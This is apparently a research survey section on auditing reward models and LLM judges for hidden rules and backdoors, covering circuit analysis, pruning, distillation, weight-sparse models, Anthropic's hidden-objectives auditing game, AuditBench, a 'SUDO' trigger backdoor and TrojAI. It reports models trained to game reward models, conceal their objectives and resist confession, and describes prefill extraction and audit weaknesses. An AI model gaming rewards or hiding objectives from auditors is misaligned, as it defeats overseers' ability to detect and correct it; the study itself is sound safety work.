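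When Feldhus and colleagues traced the larger models on different halves of the data, they found mostly the same components but different top-ranked edges. They suggest that these models have several equivalent pathways to the same verdict. An auditor who has found one pathway can't assume that a hidden rule would use it.

To ignore everything outside a circuit, an auditor needs a much stronger result. Let $c(x)$ be what the circuit computes on input *x*, let *u* and *u′* be any two states that the rest of the network could be in, and let *r* be the resulting score. The auditor has to show that for every input

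$$\big|\,r(c(x),u) - r(c(x),u')\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.1 points, no rule outside the circuit could add 3 points to any score. Restoring edges on a few hundred ordinary pairs doesn't establish that bound, because those pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible values of *x* and *u*. A proof would have to cover the worst case, and such proofs have so far worked only on very small transformers.

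Developers could avoid the need for a proof by deleting everything outside the circuit and using what remains as the judge. A rule that lay entirely in the deleted part could no longer affect a score. But the circuit alone would have to judge well enough to be usable.

### Cutting skills out of a general model

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested how well such cutting works. They pruned networks by estimating how much removing each neuron would change the error on a chosen task, deleting the neurons that mattered least, and briefly training the rest to recover lost performance.

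They began with small networks that had learned two unrelated skills on strings of zeros and ones. When they pruned a network as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little further training often brought back part of the other. How much came back depended on the network's random starting weights. When they trained the network on the wanted skill before pruning, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning. Developers can therefore sometimes make a general network narrow, at least when it is tiny and has only a few separate skills.

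The results were different for Llama 3.2 1B, a real language model, which the researchers pruned to predict Python code. Deleting neurons quickly raised its error, but further training on Python repaired the damage. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning and retraining worked better than training a new model or having one imitate a larger Llama. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that this method could find.

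Pruning a judge makes it smaller, but the neurons that survive may still contain parts of many unrelated skills, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to audit it. Michaud and colleagues used a simple pruning method and say that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They also didn't measure what the pruned Llama could still do outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show how narrow it had become.

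### Training a narrow judge from scratch

A developer could avoid unwanted skills by never teaching them, but some narrow skills seem to need broad training. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network had to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones at 16 chosen positions, divided into four groups of four. None of the 40 networks trained only on the full task learned it. When the training data also included the easier question about each group alone, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million.

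The easier questions help because a network can first work out whether each group is odd or even and then combine the four answers, which is much simpler than handling 16 positions at once. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Judging an assistant's answers looks more like the layered case. To tell whether a proof is valid, a judge has to read mathematical prose, follow algebra and notice a missing assumption, and it can learn very little of that from a label saying which of two proofs is better.

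Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills or comes from a single unified algorithm. Their experiments can't settle this. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to transfer just the ones they need, but a strong narrow model may be much harder to make if the ability comes from a single algorithm.

### Whether a distilled judge would copy a hidden rule

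Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher. For a judge, the teacher could score a million answers, and the student would learn to minimise the average of

$$\big(r_{\text{student}}(x,y) - r_{\text{teacher}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The student learns only from the scores, so it can't directly copy anything that doesn't affect them. Suppose the teacher adds half a point to every recommendation of Norvik, the invented hosting company, and 2,000 of the million answers recommend it. A student that imitates the teacher well will probably learn the same preference. But if the teacher adds 3 points for a phrase that appears in one answer in a billion, the million answers will almost certainly not include it, and a student that starts from random weights will have nothing to learn the rule from.

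Distillation therefore tends to copy common faults and lose rare ones. This helps an auditor, because sampling can find the common faults. The benefit disappears if an attacker can add answers containing the trigger to the training data.

Experiments on language models partly support this reasoning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) started with models that researchers had trained to lose a skill, such as Korean or multiplication. These models quickly regained the skill with further training. New models that started from random weights and learned to imitate the originals' outputs picked up the skill substantially more slowly, so the original weights had kept something that imitation did not transfer.

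How much information the student receives also matters. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), backdoors that make a model refuse requests passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's text, and considerably more to students trained on the values the teacher gave to every possible next token. But knowledge of a benchmark's questions did pass through text, and even through lists of numbers. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students learned to match a biased teacher's internal vector on a limited number of randomly chosen coordinates. With 500 or more coordinates, they became almost as biased as the teacher, and with only one, the effect largely disappeared. A score is also a single number, but the comparison is only suggestive because a value head's direction is learned rather than randomly chosen.

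However, Magistrali and colleagues found that a judge could pass an unrelated trait to a student through preference labels alone when both shared a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this transfer is most consistent between models with the same base, but cites recent work that found it between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The data for distilling a general judge would cover a similarly broad range. A student with random weights would probably be safer than a copy of the teacher's base model, but it would have to learn the whole task from scores.

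Student models also add their own faults. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify a bias that remains in its teacher, and that students agree with their teachers less when the difference in size is larger. A small judge distilled from a very large one will therefore misjudge some answers that its teacher judged correctly, so it needs its own audit.

### Models with very few connections

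Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify the computation itself by training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

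They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that could perform well with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient on those tasks.

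The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the text ends. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation of the circuit to find a fault on inputs they hadn't tried, which is what an auditor would want to do with one.

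Sparse weights could also help with triggers that never occur in the audit data. An auditor can search a dense model's weights for a dormant rule, but many of those weights connect components that never interact. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, calls these interference weights and explains that they can suggest a function that doesn't exist. An auditor can't easily distinguish them from a backdoor whose trigger hasn't occurred. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note about OpenAI's method, says the method's big advantage is that interference weights are certain to be absent. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

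Even so, reading all the weights is practical only for the simplest behaviours. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand them without examples of the task. They think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, which has about 1,500 connections, including those in the parts they left out of its description.

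### When the pruned circuit is not what the model does

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was less consistent. The pruning method also found circuits for behaviour that the models had no reason to learn. In a nonsense task, the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

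Another test is closer to an auditor's problem. The full model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right word is "him". It was right 89% of the time when the two people were of opposite genders and 81% when they were of the same gender. The researcher pruned it 100 times using only opposite-gender sentences, and 77 of the circuits reached the required performance. Many of those got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, as a circuit would if it chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model could not have relied on that rule, but an auditor who saw only the pruning data would have had no reason to doubt these circuits.

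The researcher blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and notes that setting removed nodes to zero, instead of to their average values as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter on the post explains that a search over a large network can choose removals whose effects cancel, and recommends testing a circuit while removing random subsets of everything else, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. This is a practical approximation to the worst-case condition for ignoring the rest of a network, though passing the test doesn't prove that the condition holds.

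An unfaithful circuit behaves differently from the original model, but this matters much less if the developer uses the circuit as the judge in place of that model, because the auditor then examines the circuit directly. The same applies to training an existing model to be sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found only limited overlap between a model's attention circuits before and after such training, because the training had reorganised the computation. The sparse model would be a poor guide to how the dense one works, but a developer could use the sparse model instead.

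The main obstacle to building a sparse judge is the compute it requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running their models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with similar ability, and they have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An 8-billion-parameter reward model has more than a hundred times as many. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models, and suggest instead training a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. Preliminary tests on two small Python tasks worked, one better than the other. A judge's inputs would be a natural choice for this method, but the sparse model would be least certain to match the dense one on inputs unlike those in training.

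### The cost in competence

A small judge can be accurate. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Puri and Prakash started from scored more than 11 points higher than GPT-4.1, a much more general model, did in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But GPT-4.1 is now old and does not reason at length before it answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current judges. The Skywork model is also still built on a general assistant, and no result for a judge with a truly narrow computation comes close to either model's score on a benchmark of this kind.

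The tasks on which researchers have found compact circuits also require little knowledge. Detecting an ungrammatical sentence or an angry restaurant review requires no knowledge of medicine or law, but judging expert work requires knowledge of the field. If an agent repairing a payment system replaces one library function with another that looks equivalent but skips a security check, the judge needs knowledge of what both functions do to catch the problem. Without it, the judge can only score the work on signs such as a tidy summary or a confident tone, and a policy trained on those scores will learn to produce those signs.

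Using a smaller judge because it is easier to audit can mean accepting more known errors to reduce the risk of unknown ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 repairs contain a serious mistake, and a large judge misses 10% of these bad repairs while a small one misses 40%. Switching to the small judge lets through 300 more bad repairs, but the auditor can be more confident that it isn't following a hidden rule. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a hidden rule is and how much damage it could do, and an auditor often can't estimate either.

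Some difficult work is easy to check. A short program can verify a proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find, and tests can catch many errors in code. For other work, developers can give a small judge the knowledge it lacks as text, such as a reference answer or test results, so that it only has to compare the work with that text. If a large model wrote the reference answer, a person can read and correct what that model contributes to the score, though a subtle error in the answer would still produce a wrong score.

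An operator could also use a small audited judge to check a large one. Suppose the difference between their scores on the same answer normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the operator flags every answer that the large judge scores more than 2 points higher, the check will catch about 84% of the answers to which a hidden rule has added 3 points, but it will also flag about 2.3% of ordinary answers. A half-point preference for Norvik would be too small to detect in a single comparison but would show clearly in the average over 1,000 answers, provided the small judge doesn't share it. The check is much weaker on expert work, where the two judges will often disagree only because the small one can't evaluate the answer properly.

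## What audits of scoring models and of assistants have found

If scoring models are easier to audit than general agents, auditors should succeed with them more often. Researchers studying assistants planted a hidden objective or behaviour and tested whether an auditor could find it, while those studying scoring models mostly measured biases they already suspected. None of these studies ran the same audit on a scoring model and a general agent built from the same base, so they allow only an indirect comparison.

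### An assistant trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They invented 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

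The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented these faults as real findings. Then they used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it had encountered only in the documents. When a prompt contained an article about a new fault, it sometimes exploited that one too. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain either result, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective. They also trained it to keep the objective secret, partly by including attempts to extract a confession in the reinforcement learning.

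Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to faults in reward models and list more than 90% of the faults.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model faults | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Prefilled replies and SAE features | 31 |
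| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

To prefill a reply, an auditor writes its opening words and lets the model continue. Team 3 prefilled replies with a supposed private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models. In a later test, 11% of the continuations of one such opening mentioned reward models or RLHF, even though the model's training had included attacks of this kind.

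All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the pretraining data they received. They could then read about the faults or ask the model to list them. Team 4, which did not have the data, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have succeeded by asking the model about the invented Oxford study behind the faults, which the model would describe to anyone who asked about it by name, but the team never learned of the study.

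Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work, calls access to the training data crucial and advises against strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance. The first two teams were not independent, because they began as a single team. The organisers split it after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up. A real hidden objective also might not come with documents that explain it.

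### What the SAEs added

Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read the SAE features that were most active at the full stop. The researcher had to go through almost 200 features to reach the one for reward-model faults. Team 1 could have solved the game without looking inside the model, although this method at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. Marks and colleagues later used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence, and one of the synthetic documents came up 20th.

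SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour than from a description of it. A search for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returned other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included one for reward-model faults. Changing this feature's strength changed how likely the model was to write about chocolate, which connects the documents to the behaviour. For some faults, though, the change went in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected, and they could not explain why. They conclude that SAEs can in principle help with an audit, but that more blind tests are needed to show whether they do in practice.

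### A replication and 56 more models

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. The resulting model was harder to interrogate. After training against confessions, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the auditor prefilled its replies. Two other methods that had sometimes worked on the original model failed on the new one: having the model write the user's side of a conversation, which had exposed the faults in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant, which had exposed them in 11.4%.

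An SAE trained on the ordinary Llama contained a feature that was active where the new model exploited a fault, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the ordinary Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual description would not have pointed an auditor to reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

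*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test of auditing methods than a single model with a single objective. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

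The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
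| Prefilled replies, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. The three best tools helped much less on models trained on conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessions. Tools that analyze the model's internals helped mainly on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

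Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. In some cases the agent rarely used the tool, and in others it couldn't separate the evidence from noise or turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger auditing model might do better, but the test was generous, because the agent knew that each of the 56 models had a planted behaviour and had ten chances to name it. Since no model lacked a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one that wasn't there.

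### Old biases in new reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa. The researchers tested for biases that others had reported in reward models or language models, and tried to remove several with a simple correction.

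The correction works on the last internal vector *h*. Suppose the bias is against answers that express doubt. The researchers average *h* over answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", average it over the same answers without those words, and take the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction *p*. They then remove the part of *h* that lies along *p*. Because the value head is linear, the corrected score is

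$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

If an answer has a value of 4 along *p* and the head's weight on that direction is −0.5, doubt lowers the answer's score by 2 points, and the correction adds those points back.

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favours long answers; several newer models penalise them | Significantly smaller |
| Doubt | Accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expresses doubt | Smaller in all five models |
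| Position | Accuracy varies by 2–28% with the place of the correct option | Significantly smaller in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | Models prefer the user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases, on questions they otherwise get right | No reduction without a cost, such as less agreement with users who are right |
| Style of a particular language model | Scores are weakly correlated with how typical the text is of that model | One direction does not describe the bias well |

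The developers of the newer models curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. On school mathematics problems, some of these models now choose a wrong answer of normal length over a correct one more than twice as long. An auditor who checked only whether the old bias was gone would have approved a model with the opposite bias.

The correction fails on agreement because it removes everything along *p*, including information the model needs. Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, and the models seem to represent good and bad agreement along much the same direction. Fein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to make the models favour confident wording only when an answer was correct. In one Qwen-based model, the full correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In a Llama-based model from the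 same developer, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged.

The corrections for length, doubt and position did little harm to the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1% before and at least 69.3% after. In the one test of practical gain on mathematics, the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem, and correcting for length raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

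These results support the claim that the last vector of a reward model is a convenient place to measure and correct a bias. They don't show that an auditor could discover a bias this way, because the researchers had to name the bias and have contrasting examples of it before they could compute *p*.

### A planted trigger in a reward model

For *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich looked for changes that reverse a reward model's preference between two answers without changing what the answers mean. They paraphrased both answers, or appended a warning to the better one and praise to the worse one. One model had a backdoor planted by poisoning 10% of its training data, and for that model they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt.

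They then trained a small classifier to tell the altered pairs from ordinary ones, using either the reward model's raw activations or its SAE features. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on pairs of answers about harmlessness.

| Reward model | Change | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Added phrases | 68.9% | 93.9% |
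| Poisoned 7-billion-parameter model | Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The classifier's 92.7% accuracy is not comparable with the 58% that the best tool achieved in *AuditBench*, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples that contained the trigger. An auditor who has such examples has already found the backdoor. The researchers report that SAE features kept their advantage on unseen variants of the changes. That result is more useful, but the auditor still has to know what kind of change to train on.

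False alarms would be another problem in daily use. Suppose one in 10,000 inputs contains the trigger and the classifier misclassifies 7.3% of inputs, both with and without the trigger. It would then flag about 730 ordinary inputs for each input that contains the trigger. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

The researchers also used the SAE features for repair. Suppressing those that the trigger activated most abnormally restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the triggered pairs and preserved it in 95.6% of the ordinary ones. A single fixed trigger word seems to be an easy case, since this worked less well for paraphrases, whose effects are spread over more features. In a Qwen-based model, suppression corrected only 44% of the paraphrased pairs and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

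### Moving a judge's scores from inside

Generative judges have similar weaknesses. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues unrelated to the answers' content. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much weaker and less consistent effects. Llama 3.1 8B took off an average of 1.56 points when a note said that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, but it also took off points when the note said that most had found it helpful.

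The researchers then studied the activations of three of the judges, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of cue, they estimated the direction in which it moved the activations. Adding this direction while the judge read an answer with no cue lowered the score much as the cue would have, and subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. A random direction of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had more effect than a random one but less than half the effect of the matching direction, so the directions for different cues partly overlap.

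Xu and colleagues also used these directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions or train the predictor, a simple linear predictor had an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. A more complex predictor did better than the linear one on familiar benchmarks, at 0.93, but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

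The transfer is encouraging because an operator could use such a predictor to flag doubtful scores on subjects that the auditor never tested. But only the questions were new, and the cues were of the same seven types in training and testing, so the result does not show that the predictor would detect other types. The steering experiments show that these directions can influence the score, but Xu and colleagues accept that the experiments do not show that the judge normally relies on them.

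Steering gave clearer results in Xu and colleagues' study than in *AuditBench*, where steering a model towards honesty made the auditing agent less successful. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues could adjust the strength of each direction by watching a number, whereas an auditor who steers an assistant has to interpret more text. This gives some practical support to the claim that a single output makes an audit easier, and it comes from models that are general assistants underneath.

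### Backdoors in classifiers and language models

The nearest thing to a single audit of both narrow and general models is TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It began in 2019 and challenged research teams to decide whether a finished model contained a trojan, or backdoor. The models included image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing systems and, in later rounds, large language models.

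*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods for detecting trojans. One of these, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, when the auditor has a reference set of other models for comparison. It is much less effective on large and complex models, because a trojan's traces are lost among the other parameters. The executive summary gives no figure for the decline.

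The other method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

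Detection worked better on classifiers than on language models, but this may not be because classifiers are narrower. The language models were also much larger, and their triggers could be subtler. The number of models available for testing can also differ. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language-model round in which teams had two poisoned versions of Llama 2 7B to learn from and 12 models to test, half of them clean. With only 12 test models, a detector that guessed at random would reach an AUC of 0.75 or more about 9% of the time.

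Trigger inversion needs a target output to search for. For an image classifier with ten classes, the auditor can try each class in turn, looking for a pattern that makes the classifier assign any picture to it. For a language model, the harmful output could be almost any text. A reward model has just two targets, a higher score and a lower one, so this part of the search is even simpler than for the classifier. But a reward model reads the same range of text as a language model and may have just as many parameters, so the problems with inputs and with weight analysis remain.

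The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These are shortcuts that a model learns in ordinary training, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. The web-address features in the early GPT-J preference model may be a mild example. An auditor who finds a phrase that lowers many scores may be unable to tell whether somebody planted it, but the developer needs to fix it either way. According to the report, removing a trojan completely without harming the model is an unsolved problem.

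### What separates the two records besides breadth

Most audits of scoring models began with a suspected fault, while the teams in Anthropic's game had to work out what was wrong. This alone could explain much of the difference in results. If somebody had told Team 4 to test whether the assistant adds chocolate to recipes, the team could have confirmed the fault in minutes. No one in these studies gave blind teams a reward model with a hidden goal. The exhaustive one-token search came closer to an open investigation, and the faults it found had arisen naturally.

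Whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones depends on how researchers plant them. A planted fault often has a single cause, such as a trigger word or a small set of documents, which makes it easier to trace than a natural bias that may come from thousands of preference labels, each contributing a little. But researchers also trained the assistants to conceal their faults, and nobody trained Skywork's models to hide their dislike of long answers. In *AuditBench*, the training method alone could make one model much harder to audit than another with the same hidden behaviour.

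The models also differ in size. The reward models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and the judges whose activations Xu and colleagues studied have at most 14 billion, while the open assistants have 70 billion. The most capable agents are probably much larger. If a small reward model is easier to audit than a large assistant, the reason may be its size rather than its narrow task.

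Access matters at least as much. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams with the training data succeeded and the one without it failed. Developers can search a reward model's preference data in the same way, but they are less likely to find an explanation there. The game's synthetic documents described the faults in plain English, whereas an auditor who read one of the 500 preference pairs that favour "as the lighthouse shows" would see nothing wrong with it.

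An auditor of a reward model also can't use the methods that worked best on assistants, because a reward model writes nothing. The top three tools in *AuditBench* all get a model to write something revealing, and prefilled replies helped two of the three successful teams in the game. A generative judge can still answer questions, which is an advantage for auditing the broader design that the numbered argument for narrow models leaves out. It is unclear how long this advantage will last. The replication shows that training can already suppress most confessions. Preferences are harder to hide in scores than in text, because a reward model that hid its preferences completely would no longer act on them.

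A fair test would start with one base model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and turn copies of it into reward models and assistants. Researchers would plant the same conditional preference for Norvik in half of each group and leave the rest clean. Auditors with equal time and data access would then have to identify the faulty models and what was wrong with them. Puri and Prakash took a step in this direction by training a reward model and its base on the same harmful pairs, but they compared how far each model's preferences moved, not how easily an auditor could detect the change.

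The test would need roughly 70 faulty models of each kind to have a good chance of establishing a difference if auditors found the fault in 58% of the reward models and 35% of the assistants. That gap is about as large as the one between the best tool and no tool in *AuditBench*. Human teams could hardly audit that many models, but automated auditors could. *AuditBench* ran its agent 16 times on each of 56 models for every tool it tested.
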